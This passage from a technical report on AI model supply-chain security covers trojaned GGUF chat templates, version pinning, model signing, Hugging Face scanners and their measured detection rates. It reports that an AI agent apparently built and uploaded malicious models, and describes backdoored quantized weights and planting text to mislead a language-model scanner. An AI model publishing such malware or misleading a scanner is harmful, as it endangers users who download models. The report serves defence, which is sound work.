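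The code collected passwords and access keys from the server and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face. A firewall configured to trust Hugging Face would allow the upload, so ThreatRoundup advises organisations to let their model servers download from the hub but not write to it.

Current versions of Transformers and PyTorch block repository code and hostile pickles by default, and Transformers runs templates in a sandbox. Some other serving programs run them without a sandbox.

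JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the model. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the agent tested the code on its own machine and published its own keys. About five hours later the same account, under a new name, uploaded mistral-7b-utterance, which contained hostile code and no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that data had been stolen from a real victim.

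The second upload contains no weights, so a ranking that scores file format by the weights would have nothing to score. If the absence of a pickle counts in a model's favor, the upload would rank above a legitimate model like distilbert-student. Missing weights should therefore disqualify a model. Users might notice that such an upload cannot answer anything, but by then the code would already have run.

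### Changes after upload

Mir2k's attacker published the attack in stages. The two models appeared on 22 and 24 November with the trojan already inside but with ordinary chat templates. According to Faisal, the attacker replaced both templates twice on 26 November, about nine hours apart. Anyone who downloaded the files before that day has the trojan but not the instruction that leads users to start it.

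A reviewer who read the template on 25 November would have found nothing wrong with it. That finding would have been correct, but it would not have applied to the file that the same repository offered a day later. A scan result also goes out of date when the publisher replaces a file, so a ranking should treat every new version as unreviewed.

In GGUF, even a small change to the template changes the hash of the whole file. A reviewer can't tell from the hash whether the publisher corrected a template, retrained the weights or added a program, and has to compare the parts of the old and new files separately to find out. This is easier with safetensors models, which usually keep the template in a small separate file.

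### Pinning a version and its limits

The remedy is to pin the whole model to one exact version, as Hugging Face advises for repository code. KIberblick recommends recording the commit and the file's SHA-256 hash, and distributing that file from an internal registry. ThreatRoundup also recommends having the serving program use a reviewed template from a separate file instead of the one inside the model.

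Pinning also helps when another publisher takes over a repository's name. Unit 42 found that software that fetches a model by name alone can receive another publisher's files after the original owner deletes or transfers the repository. A commit hash from the old repository should not exist in the new one, so a pinned download would fail instead of fetching the wrong model.

But a pin preserves whatever was in the file at the time. An organisation that pinned a Mir2k model on 24 November would have avoided the later template but kept the trojan, while one that pinned it on 27 November would have kept both. Pinning also delays legitimate fixes, such as those to Gemma 4's chat template, until someone reviews and approves the newer version.

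A pinned file can also fetch hostile content from elsewhere. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that imitated an OpenAI model and included a Python script for users to run. The script looked up its next command on a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. The timdedid template also relied on a script from an outside website. In both cases, the attacker could change what the victim's machine downloaded and every hash would still match. Organisations can reduce this risk by blocking their model servers from contacting addresses they don't need.

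## Signed models in NVIDIA's catalogue

A matching hash shows that a file is the one a reviewer approved, but not who released it. A digital signature can show both. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in the NGC Catalog, its model hub, since March 2025, according to the company's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. NVIDIA describes NGC as the first major hub to offer cryptographic signing. Hugging Face already let publishers sign individual changes to a repository, so the claim holds only for signatures that cover a whole model.

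NVIDIA's signatures follow the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) specification, which the company helped write with other members of the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS treats the weights, configuration, tokenizer and other files as a single unit. If each file had its own signature, a user could end up with genuine files from mismatched versions.

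### From a folder of files to a verified signature

The publisher's software first hashes every file in the model's folder. It can split a large file into pieces C₁ to Cₙ, hash the pieces in parallel and then hash the list of results, H(H(C₁) ‖ … ‖ H(Cₙ)). It then writes a manifest that lists each file's path and hash.

The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can produce it. Signing the manifest is enough to protect the files, because changing any listed file changes its hash. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) shows verification failing after a user deletes a signed model's configuration file. The software keeps the manifest and signature in one small file beside the model, so the method works with any file format.

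On the user's side, NVIDIA describes four steps:

1. Install the open-source model-signing tool.
2. Download the model and its signature from NGC.
3. Download NVIDIA's public certificate, which contains the public key.
4. Run the tool, which checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The certificate comes from the same NVIDIA service as the models, so an attacker who controlled that service might replace the model, signature and certificate together, and the signature check would still pass. An organisation can guard against this by confirming the certificate once through another channel and keeping its own copy.

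NVIDIA also packages models in ready-made containers called NIM, and its *Model Signature Verification* gives a longer procedure for these. The container automatically compares its downloaded files with checksums, but the user has to run the signature check. To do so, the user looks up which catalogue version the container loads, downloads that version into a separate folder and verifies it there. This confirms that the catalogue's copy is genuine, but the user still depends on the checksums for the copy in the running container.

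Checking a signature is quick for most models. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, timed the hashing this requires on a machine with 128 virtual processors. Llama 3.1 8B, at 30 gigabytes, took about one second, though the machine could probably read much of it from memory. Llama 3.1 405B, at 2.3 terabytes, took 32 minutes. Verifying the signature added about six milliseconds.

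### Company keys, certificates and Sigstore

OMS lets publishers choose the signing method. The main options differ in what the user must know beforehand and what an attacker would have to steal.

| Method | What the user has to know | What an attacker needs to sign falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Company key | The company's public key | The private key, which works until users stop trusting its public key |
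| Certificate | Which certificate authority or company certificate to trust | The private key, which works until the certificate expires or the company revokes it |
| Sigstore | The signer's account and login provider | Control of the account, or of the service that vouches for it |

Long-lived keys also burden honest publishers, who must store them safely, replace them after a leak and make sure users can find the current one.

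Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids most of this work by tying the signature to an account. The publisher logs in through a provider such as Google or Microsoft, and Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate linking a new key to that account. The certificate typically lasts ten minutes, and the publisher no longer needs the key after signing.

Sigstore records the signature in Rekor, a public log designed so that Sigstore can add entries but not remove them. The publisher receives a proof that the entry is in the log, and users can check this proof without downloading the whole log. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes.

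The log makes false signatures easier to discover. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives the example of a rogue insider who releases a model in the company's name. The company could see the insider's signature in the log. Google (2025) recommends Sigstore as the default for models, partly because an attacker cannot quietly give one victim a different version from everyone else's, but both protections depend on someone reading the log.

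NVIDIA's signature files for NIM end in ".sigstore", but the ending refers only to the file format. Users following NVIDIA's instructions check the signature against NVIDIA's certificate and do not consult Rekor, Sigstore's public log. Outsiders therefore probably can't use Rekor to look for misuse of NVIDIA's key. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, and the command in IBM's *Signature verification* specifies both the expected account and the login provider. IBM still calls the feature experimental.

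### A signature that covers 12 of 14 files

Signature coverage is a simple fraction:

coverage = files verified against the expected signer ÷ all files deployed

Suppose that a model has 14 files and its publisher signs 12 of them.

| Files | Number | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 8 | Yes |
| Index of the weights | 1 | Yes |
| Tokenizer | 3 | Yes |
| Configuration | 1 | No |
| Chat template | 1 | No |

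Coverage is 12 of 14 files, or 86 per cent. By default the tool should report an error for the two extra files, but a user can set it to ignore particular paths. IBM's command ignores two items used by the version-control software, which is harmless. If an administrator set the tool to ignore the configuration and chat template, perhaps to allow local edits, it would report success and the inventory would probably list the model as signed.

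Those two files are among the most useful to an attacker. The fake Llama model of November 2026 relied on its configuration, and the altered GGUF models relied on their templates. An attacker with access to the folder could change either file without changing any signed file.

The percentage is also a poor measure of the risk from unsigned files. If the publisher had left a licence and a read-me file unsigned instead, coverage would still be 86 per cent, but the risk would be far smaller. Measuring coverage by file size is even more misleading. With files as large as Nemotron's, the configuration and template would take up about 15 kilobytes out of 30 gigabytes, so coverage would round to 100 per cent. An inventory should therefore name the uncovered files and treat the model as unsigned if any of them can run code or change the model's behaviour.

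*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes partial signing as common. Its attack relies on templates and other files that people change or add after signing. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the attack, but the researchers consider this rare on open model hubs.

### Signatures that nobody checks

A "signed: yes" entry in an inventory may mean only that some version of the model has a signature. NGC shows a "Signed" badge on a model's page, and its command-line tool has a column headed "Has Signed Version", which suggests that the value is "True" if any version is signed. An organisation still running a version from before March 2025 could copy "True" into its inventory without having a signature for its own files.

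A signature protects users only if someone verifies it, and the study of flagged models on GitHub found no common coding pattern that included this check. Whoever verifies it must also specify the expected signer, because anyone with an email account can produce a valid Sigstore signature. A tool that accepted any signer would approve an attacker's model as readily as IBM's. The organisation should record the expected signer before downloading the model. If it takes the name from the model's own page, an impostor can supply it.

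When a signature is checked also matters, because someone can alter the file afterwards. Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025), in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, advise publishers to sign during training and users to check the signature each time they use the model. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends checking after download and, ideally, again just before loading the model into memory. Checking at each load should add little to the start-up time of a 30-gigabyte model. But half an hour of hashing at each restart may be too much for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and an organisation might reasonably verify it once and store the files where few people can change them.

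Even checking the signature at every load can let the wrong version through. One of NVIDIA's examples is a Llama model whose version name ends in "tool-calling-fix". The version before the fix presumably has its own valid signature, so an attacker who controlled downloads could supply that version and all its hashes would still match. Recording the approved version's manifest hash and comparing against it at each load would prevent this.

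### How many models have signatures

The best figures on model signing are old and concern Hugging Face's earlier system, in which publishers sign each commit, or change, to a repository. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 model repositories, or 0.21 per cent. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared Hugging Face with three software registries and also checked whether the signatures were valid.

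| Registry | What publishers sign | Signed in 2023 | Valid share of signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | Java packages | 97.1% | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | Container images | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI | Python packages | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | Changes to models | 0.1% | 23.9% |

Of about two million commits on Hugging Face, 296 had valid signatures. The researchers could not find out why the other signatures failed because Hugging Face does not publish its users' keys. A signed commit is also weaker than an OMS signature because it covers only one change, and the changes before and after it may be unsigned.

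Maven Central stands out because it requires signatures. Docker Hub has a perfect score because its tool does not let people upload a bad signature. News of attacks made little difference to signing rates, which did not noticeably rise after the 2020 SolarWinds attack, when hackers hid malicious code in updates to widely used software. Publishers who had signed once tended to keep signing. These comparisons can't prove cause and effect, but they suggest that model signing will spread mainly if hubs require it or do it automatically.

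Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, has tried automatic signing. In the prototype that OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes, a publisher uploads a model as usual and the site signs it using the publisher's Kaggle identity. The site then verifies the signature and displays the result, and users can repeat the check themselves. The case study says OMS is "integrated" into Kaggle but elsewhere calls the work an experiment, so it isn't evidence that most Kaggle models are signed.

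No one appears to have published a count of OMS signatures across the major hubs. NVIDIA's figure of 100 per cent is self-reported and covers its own models in its own catalogue.

### The Coalition for Secure AI's maturity levels

CoSAI divides model signing into three levels.

| Level | Name | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic artifact integrity | Ties the model's files to the identity of their creator |
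| 2 | Signature chaining and lineage | Links the model to the signed models and other components it came from |
| 3 | Structured attestations, model provenance and policy integration | Adds signed details of how someone made the model, which software can check against an organisation's rules |

NVIDIA's practice appears to be at level 1. Its signature file contains a manifest and a signature, and other details are optional. When Maruseac and colleagues presented OMS in June 2025, the section for those details was not yet supported.

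The difference between the first two levels matters when one company distributes another's model. NVIDIA illustrates its "Signed" badge with Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature lets a user confirm that NVIDIA released those files, but not that they match what Meta released. Confirming the match would need a signature from Meta and a link between the two.

The gap is wider for quantized models, whose weights have been rounded to fewer digits to save memory. Most GGUF models are quantized, often by someone with no connection to the original maker. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that a dishonest converter can put a valid signature on a backdoored file. The original maker's signature does not cover the quantized file, because quantization changes the weights and therefore every hash.

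A user could check whether a model was converted honestly by repeating the conversion and comparing the files. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories in August 2026 and found none that recorded everything needed to do this. All of them left out the build environment, which includes the compiler and processor settings. This result was close to inevitable because GGUF has no field for that information.

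The researchers' attempts to rebuild files were more encouraging. Using only the model cards from four repositories, they could not reproduce any of the usual 4-bit files. After they added two missing details, the compiler's treatment of certain arithmetic and, for some models, the rounding used for each tensor, seven of eight files matched exactly on standard PC processors. If converters recorded these details, users could therefore check a file's origin by rebuilding it. Without them, a level 2 signature would record only the converter's claim about where the file came from.

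CoSAI accepts this limit. In its scheme, a signature links a claim to a named signer. Users decide which signers to trust, and a signer who makes a false claim loses that trust later. The same applies at level 3, where the claims may cover a benchmark score or the training data.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature from the expected signer shows that the signer's key or account approved these exact files, but not that they are safe. A careless publisher can sign a model trained on poisoned data, and a hostile one can sign malware. Mir2k, the account behind the two GGUF models with a hidden trojan, could have signed both, and every check against Mir2k's identity would have succeeded.

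A signature also doesn't detect tampering that happened before signing. NVIDIA signs its models just before publication, so its signature would cover any changes an insider made between training and signing. CoSAI therefore recommends signing the files as soon as they exist and again on publication.

The signal is most useful when an attacker gains control of the file storage. Meiklejohn and colleagues base much of their case for signing on this danger, citing the 2023 discovery of 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens, some of which could have let a stranger upload models under the owner's name. If the owner signs with a key or account kept apart from the hub, a stolen token is not enough to produce a matching signature. A dishonest hub employee or an intruder in the organisation's own storage would face the same obstacle.

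Automatic signing by a hub weakens this protection. Under Kaggle's design, someone who took over a publisher's account could upload a malicious model and have it signed in that publisher's name. The owner might notice the entry in Rekor, but users who downloaded the model before then would have seen a valid signature. Automatic signing may still be worthwhile, since few publishers sign by hand, but an organisation should rate a hub's signature below one that the publisher made separately.

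Meiklejohn and colleagues model their proposal on Certificate Transparency, a public log of website certificates that followed the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a certificate issuer. The log lets a website's owner find a false certificate and act on it, but does not stop anyone from issuing one. The researchers argue that models need the same kind of detection because nobody has managed to prevent the underlying problems, such as stolen tokens and impersonation.

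They also consider the opposing view that model signing is premature and too slow. Their timings show that it is fast enough for all but the largest models. To address the concern that signing is premature, they propose that hubs adopt it first, so that it doesn't depend on fast-changing model software. Experience with Python packages makes this harder to judge. PyPI, the main collection of these packages, dropped its older signatures in 2023 because few publishers used them and users could not verify many of those that existed. Sigstore removes much of the key trouble behind those failures, but it does not make users check signatures.

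While few models are signed, a missing signature is almost no evidence that a model is malicious. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is malicious and that attackers never sign (both assumptions are invented). If 0.21 per cent of models are signed, as on Hugging Face in 2023, learning that a model is unsigned raises the chance that it is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 998. A ranking that gave signatures much weight would mostly separate NVIDIA and IBM from universities and small developers.

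A missing signature matters more when the publisher always signs its models. If a file is labelled as a new NVIDIA release from NGC but has no signature, something has probably gone wrong. A ranking should therefore compare each model with its publisher's usual signing practice.

### An ordering of signing states

The following order runs from most to least assurance. "All files" means every file that can run code or affect the model's behaviour.

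| Place | Signing state | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All files verified against the expected signer at every load | Accept as unchanged since signing |
| 2 | All files verified against the expected signer once, then kept in restricted storage | Accept, but rely on the storage for later changes |
| 3 | A signature exists, but nobody has verified it | Verify it, and treat the model as unsigned until then |
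| 4 | No signature, from a publisher that does not usually sign | Rely on a pinned hash and the other signals |
| 5 | No signature, from a publisher that always signs | Hold the model until the publisher explains |
| 6 | Verification fails, or the signature belongs to someone else | Do not load the model |

A model whose signature leaves out the configuration or chat template belongs in fourth place, however many other files it covers. Third and fourth place offer the same protection today, but a few minutes' work could move a model out of third. Some signature failures in sixth place will have innocent causes, such as an expired certificate or an extra file in the folder. On Maven Central, problems with public keys accounted for more than 99 per cent of failed signatures in 2023. A model that fails should still stay offline until someone has found the cause, because an attack may produce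 the same error message.

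## What Hugging Face's scanners find and miss

Signatures identify who released a model, while scanners check its files for hostile content. Hugging Face scans every upload, so an organisation that downloads a model from the site usually already has some scan results, which come from five scanners.

| Scanner | Run by | What it looks for |
|---|---|---|
| ClamAV | Hugging Face, with Cisco | Known malware in any file, and dangerous instructions in common pickle files |
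| Picklescan | Hugging Face | The functions that a pickle would import |
| Guardian | Protect AI | Attacks that use pickle, Keras and some other formats |
| JFrog's scanner | JFrog | Code inside model files, and whether its purpose is malicious |
| VirusTotal | VirusTotal | A match with a file that VirusTotal has already analysed |

According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, ClamAV scans every file after each commit. It used to find only ordinary malware, but Cisco, which maintains it, has since added detection for pickles. In October 2025, Hugging Face added VirusTotal, a service that pools the results of many antivirus engines. In *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security*, xcid and bquintero write that Hugging Face looks up each file's hash in VirusTotal's records. A file that VirusTotal has never analysed therefore gets no status.

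Hugging Face's website shows a badge beside each scanned file and lets users open the scanners' reports. For pickles, it also lists the imported functions and highlights suspicious ones. If any file is unsafe, the site displays a warning for the whole repository. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. In *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face warns that its import scan is "not 100% foolproof" and leaves the final check to the user.

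Several clean badges are weaker evidence of safety than they appear, because the scanners overlap. VirusTotal (2025) announced that it was adding picklescan and ModelScan, an open-source scanner from Protect AI, to its own tools. Cisco described ClamAV as the only antivirus engine on VirusTotal focused on AI models. A clean result from VirusTotal may therefore partly repeat the other scanners' results.

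### Lists of functions

Picklescan reads a pickle's instructions without running them, extracts the names of the functions the pickle would import and compares them with lists of safe and dangerous functions. ModelScan relies mainly on a list of dangerous functions. Fickling instead flags any function that is not on a list of safe ones.

A list of function names can't show how a file uses those functions. Python's getattr, for example, fetches a named part of an object. The official YOLO11 model uses it to rebuild one of its own components, but an attacker could use it to reach a dangerous function. ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling all flag YOLO11, which may explain why it is among the flagged models on GitHub.

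Pickle scanners also examine only pickle files. The fake OpenAI Privacy Filter repository used a Python script instead. The script downloaded its malware from elsewhere, so no scan of the repository could have examined the malware itself. The Hacker News reports that the repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated that number.

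### Tracing what a file would do

JFrog's scanner analyses the code it finds inside a model, according to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, because such code is not always malicious. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DITTO*, take this idea further for pickles. DITTO, their research scanner, works in four steps:

1. It lets the real loading library, such as PyTorch, find the pickle inside the model file, and takes over just before the library would run it.
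2. It simulates the routine instructions. When the pickle would import a function, call one or alter an object, DITTO records the step without carrying it out.
3. It discards every step that has no connection with a possibly dangerous one.
4. It gives the remaining steps to a language model, which judges whether they fit the normal rebuilding of a model.

DITTO cut the full trace of one malicious file from 258 steps to two. In those two steps, the pickle imported eval, a function that runs text as code, and called it on text the attacker had supplied. DITTO flagged the file because of that call, whereas a list-based scanner would have flagged it for the name eval alone.

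Tracing takes about 4.2 seconds a file, while the other scanners take a quarter of a second or less. The verdict also depends on the language model. DITTO missed 24 of 92 malicious files when it used GPT-4.1-nano instead of the default model, though most of those 24 were harmless demonstrations of an attack. It made no mistakes with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An attacker could also plant text in the file to mislead the language model. Qin and colleagues tried this once and DITTO still caught the attack, but they accept that a more skilful attempt might succeed.

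### Running a model in isolation

A third method is to load the model on an isolated machine and observe its behavior. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2026) describes MOAT, a system based on the observation that models do very few things to the computer they run on. Two PyTorch models load in much the same way, whereas a text editor and a web browser behave quite differently from each other.

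The researchers ran about 1,600 models they assumed were harmless and listed the actions that were normal for each library at each stage, such as loading or answering. Each list has between 4 and 21 entries. MOAT then starts the library, completes its set-up and records every request to the operating system while the model loads or runs. It flags any action that is not on the list. For instance, if a model stored on the local disk tries to contact a remote server while loading, MOAT will flag it regardless of how the attacker hid the code.

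This should help with new attacks. The researchers tried MOAT on 31 demonstration files, most of them based on known flaws in Keras and PyTorch, without giving it rules for those flaws. It caught all 31, including attacks that start only when the model answers a question. While testing harmless models, the researchers also noticed a weakness in Keras that was not yet public.

But MOAT can assess only what happens during the test. In the researchers' largest trial, it could not assess 12 per cent of files because they needed software missing from the test machine. The researchers also left three malicious models out of another trial because their attacks worked only on Windows and the test machine ran Linux. Malware may also hide its harmful behaviour when it detects a test. MOAT has no defence against this, though its designers know of no model file that does it. However, the malware behind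 the fake Privacy Filter did check for virtual machines and other signs of analysis, so attackers in this area already have the technique.

Digregorio and colleagues describe Hugging Face's scanners as static, meaning they read files without running them. MOAT and DITTO are research tools that don't protect the site's users today, so their results show only what is possible.

### Measured detection and false alarms

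Qin and colleagues compared DITTO with three existing scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious pickle-based models.

| Scanner | Files it could not scan (of 1,051) | Malicious files caught (of 92) | Harmless files flagged (of those scanned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 218 | 76 (83%) | 4.9% |
| Picklescan | 18 | 85 (92%) | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 12 | 82 (89%) | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 0 | 92 (100%) | 0.7% |

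The middle column counts files the scanner could not open as missed, because the user gets no warning either way. Qin and colleagues exclude these files. By their method, ModelScan missed 8.4 per cent of malicious files, Fickling 1.2 per cent and picklescan none.

DITTO's score needs the most caution, since its designers also assembled the test and built two of the malicious files to exploit a weakness they had found in other scanners. The harmless files are atypical, as they include 685 that had no valid result on Hugging Face and 21 chosen because the site had labelled them unsafe.

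Those 21 came from a survey of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Of the 8,859 files that might contain a pickle and had valid scan results, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 and found no malicious code, so every "unsafe" label in this sample was wrong. But only 0.2 per cent of the files got that label, far below picklescan's false-alarm rate in the test, probably because Hugging Face can label a file with an unfamiliar import "caution" instead of "unsafe".

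Digregorio and colleagues tested several tools on 334 models, most of them from the collection that Kellas and colleagues used for PickleBall. The researchers disagreed with the original labels on 21 files. Eighteen only print a message, and the other three fail to run or never start their code. They therefore reported results with the original labels and with their own.

| Tool | False alarms, if the 21 are harmless | Missed, if the 21 are harmless | False alarms, if the 21 are malicious | Missed, if the 21 are malicious |
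|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 12.7% | 8.5% | 6.3% | 8.8% |
| ModelTracer | 0.4% | 28.8% | 0.4% | 47.5% |
| Fickling | 42.5% | 0% | 37.8% | 0% |
| MOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 26.2% |

MOAT misses a quarter of the malicious files if files that print "hello" count as attacks, and none if they don't. A company deciding what to delete probably shouldn't count them, but someone who uploads such a file may be practising for a real attack. Like MOAT, ModelTracer runs the model, but it misses far more malicious files because it looks for a few suspicious actions instead of listing the normal ones.

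Fickling's false-alarm rate is 37.8 per cent in Digregorio and colleagues' test and 99.5 per cent in Qin and colleagues' test. The tests used different files, but the gap is probably mainly due to the teams running Fickling in different modes. Digregorio and colleagues describe a mode that checks imports against trusted AI libraries. Qin and colleagues used a default that permits only a few basic Python types, which almost no real model can satisfy. ModelScan's results are more consistent across the two tests, but both teams used files from the PickleBall collection, so the second test only partly confirms the first.

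The best evidence on how common malicious models are comes from MOAT's largest trial, in which Digregorio and colleagues ran 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files from Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. MOAT flagged 23 files, or about one in 3,400, and a manual check confirmed that all of them were malicious. The true rate may be higher, because nobody checked the files that MOAT passed and the trial covered only what files do when loaded.

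### Where scanners disagree

JFrog, for example, examined a file called THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl and judged it harmless, but the other relevant scanners on Hugging Face had marked it unsafe. JFrog used the case to promote its own scanner, which it says removes 96 per cent of the site's false alarms. There appears to be no independent test of that figure.

PickleBall, PyTorch's weights_only mode, Fickling and ModelTracer all rejected a sentiment model called twitter-roberta-base-sentiment, while Hugging Face's scanners passed it. Kellas and colleagues had counted it among their 84 malicious files, but Qin's and Digregorio's teams each examined it by hand and found nothing malicious. The first three tools flagged functions missing from their lists of safe ones, and ModelTracer flagged a network request from one of the libraries the model needs. Agreement among four tools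 is therefore weak evidence that a file is malicious if they all flag the same unfamiliar library.

Scanners can also disagree because one has a newer rule. In early 2025, Digregorio disclosed a way to run code through Keras files even with safe mode on. Protect AI wrote detection rules for it and Hugging Face added them, but other scanners on the site still passed such files weeks later. A user who went by the majority of scan results would have trusted a file that the scanner with the newer rules had flagged.

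### Files built to pass

Researchers have repeatedly made malicious files that scanners do not flag. Qin and colleagues tested seven such files from another team, and ModelScan, picklescan and Fickling failed to scan any of them. They also tested two files of their own. ModelScan passed both, picklescan flagged both and Fickling could not read either. DITTO caught all nine, as expected of a tool designed with these files in mind.

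In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models on Hugging Face that the site had not marked unsafe, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Exploit Novel Attack Technique*. The models looked like tests of a new method rather than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of ReversingLabs reporting them.

A failed scan is dangerous if the user treats it as a pass. Of the 9,544 pickle files in Qin and colleagues' survey, 685 (7.2 per cent) had no valid result, including one from IBM's Granite series with 2.6 million downloads a month. Cloudsmith's *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks* gives an example of a stricter rule that rejects a model if its scan is incomplete or returns any result other than safe. This would stop files that break the scanner, but it would also delay popular models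 until someone scanned them another way.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose that one model in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner catches 70 per cent of malicious models and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. All three figures are invented. Among 100,000 models, the results would be:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Harmless | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

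Only 70 of the 1,069 flagged models (about 6.5 per cent) are malicious. Harmless models are so much more common than malicious ones that even a low false-positive rate makes most flags false alarms. A flagged model is worth inspecting, but the flag is weak grounds for accusing its publisher.

The value of a clean result depends on the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − f)

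Here the factor is 0.30 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.30. A clean scan lowers the chance that a model is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3,300. The factor doesn't depend on how common malicious models are, so it is useful for comparing models whose starting odds are uncertain.

Attackers can reduce that benefit by testing a file and changing it until it passes, since ClamAV, picklescan, ModelScan and Fickling are all free to download. If the detection rate falls to 10 per cent, the factor becomes 0.90 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.91. A model that passes the scan then still has a 1 in 1,100 chance of being malicious, so passing should barely change its rank.

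The measured rates give better factors. ModelScan's give a factor of about 0.09 for files it manages to scan. Picklescan missed none of the 85 malicious files it scanned, which would make its factor zero, but with so few files the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence), for a factor of about 0.05. These figures apply only if the next malicious file resembles the ones in the test, and an attacker who tests a file against the scanners first will make sure that it does not. It is therefore safer to assume a factor of 0.91 for a targeted attack, and 0.30 or lower for careless or recycled malware.

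A second clean result helps only if the second scanner has different weaknesses. If a clean result from each of two scanners multiplies the odds by 0.30, the two together multiply them by 0.09 if the scanners are independent, but only by 0.30 if they miss the same files. Seven files got past all three existing scanners, which suggests that the combined figure is closer to 0.30. Running the file in isolation would probably add more to a list-based scan than a second list-based scan would.

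All of these factors concern hostile code. A clean scan barely changes the odds of a backdoor in the weights, because none of the scanners on Hugging Face is advertised as testing for one. For a safetensors file, a clean scan also provides little new information about hostile code.

### What a scan history should contain

A "clean" entry in an inventory is useful only if a reader can tell what was clean, and when. A scan history needs five items for each scan:

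| Item | Why the organisation needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact version of every file (its hash) | The publisher may have replaced a file since the scan |
| Scanner, with its version and settings | The same tool can give very different results in another mode |
| Date of the scan | Later rules may catch what earlier ones missed |
| Result, in the scanner's own terms | "Caution" and "unsafe" lead to different actions |
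| Files skipped, and why | A clean result may cover only part of the model |

The website's badge is not a substitute for this record. Hugging Face advises owners to remove a suspicious file and notes that the repository will then appear safe again. An organisation that downloaded the model a week before the removal would still have the file, but would find no sign of it in the repository today.

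In a question titled *ClamAV*, a user on Hugging Face's forum reports that the program cannot scan files larger than 2 gigabytes. Nemotron's weights come in ten files of about 3 gigabytes each. Unless Hugging Face has found a way around the limit, a clean ClamAV result for that repository would cover everything except the weights.

With a proper record, an organisation can distinguish three easily confused states. One is "never scanned", which provides no evidence either way and so doesn't change the estimated risk.

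"Clean long ago" means that the deployed files passed a scanner that lacked today's rules. A Keras file that used Digregorio's method would have passed before Protect AI wrote its rules. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* reports that the company added four detection modules between October 2024 and the following spring. Old results may also stay on display. In March 2025 Hugging Face said that a visit to a repository's page could also trigger a malware scan, but its current documentation mentions only commits. If only commits trigger scans, a file that nobody has changed since 2024 may still show a ClamAV result from before Cisco added pickle detection. An old result also doesn't cover files that have since changed, as the chat templates in the malicious GGUF models did within days of their upload.

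"Clean now" means that a current scanner has passed the exact files in use. A pass is stronger evidence when the scan is run some weeks after the model's upload, because an attacker can test a file against the scanners available before upload but not against later versions. Organisations can get this benefit with little effort by rescanning their stored copies whenever the scanner's rules change.

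### An ordering of scan states

The following order runs from most to least assurance about hostile code. The one-month limit is a judgement and not a measured threshold.

| Place | Scan state | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every deployed file clean on a current scan, at least a month after upload | Accept, and scan again when the rules change |
| 2 | Every deployed file clean on a current scan, less than a month after upload | Accept for low-risk uses, and repeat the scan after a month |
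| 3 | The same files clean on an old scan | Scan again |
| 4 | Never scanned, scan failed, files skipped, or files changed since the scan | Scan before use, by another method if necessary |
| 5 | Flagged, cause unknown | Keep offline until someone has examined the file |
| 6 | Flagged and confirmed malicious | Remove, and check every machine that loaded it |

A flagged model ranks below one that nobody has scanned because the flag raises the odds that the model is malicious, even if only slightly. Distilbert-student stays in fifth place until a reviewer learns which functions its pickle calls and why. If the cause of the flag is harmless, the reviewer can move the model up to the place its other results justify, and should record the reason with the file's hash so that nobody repeats the investigation after the next alarm.

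## Base models and training data in 97,940 bills of materials

Scanners examine a model's files but can't show where the weights came from. An AI bill of materials is meant to record this provenance. *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (Sheh and Geappen, 2025) compares such a bill to the ingredients list on a food packet, and a model card, the description that a publisher writes for users, to the nutrition label.

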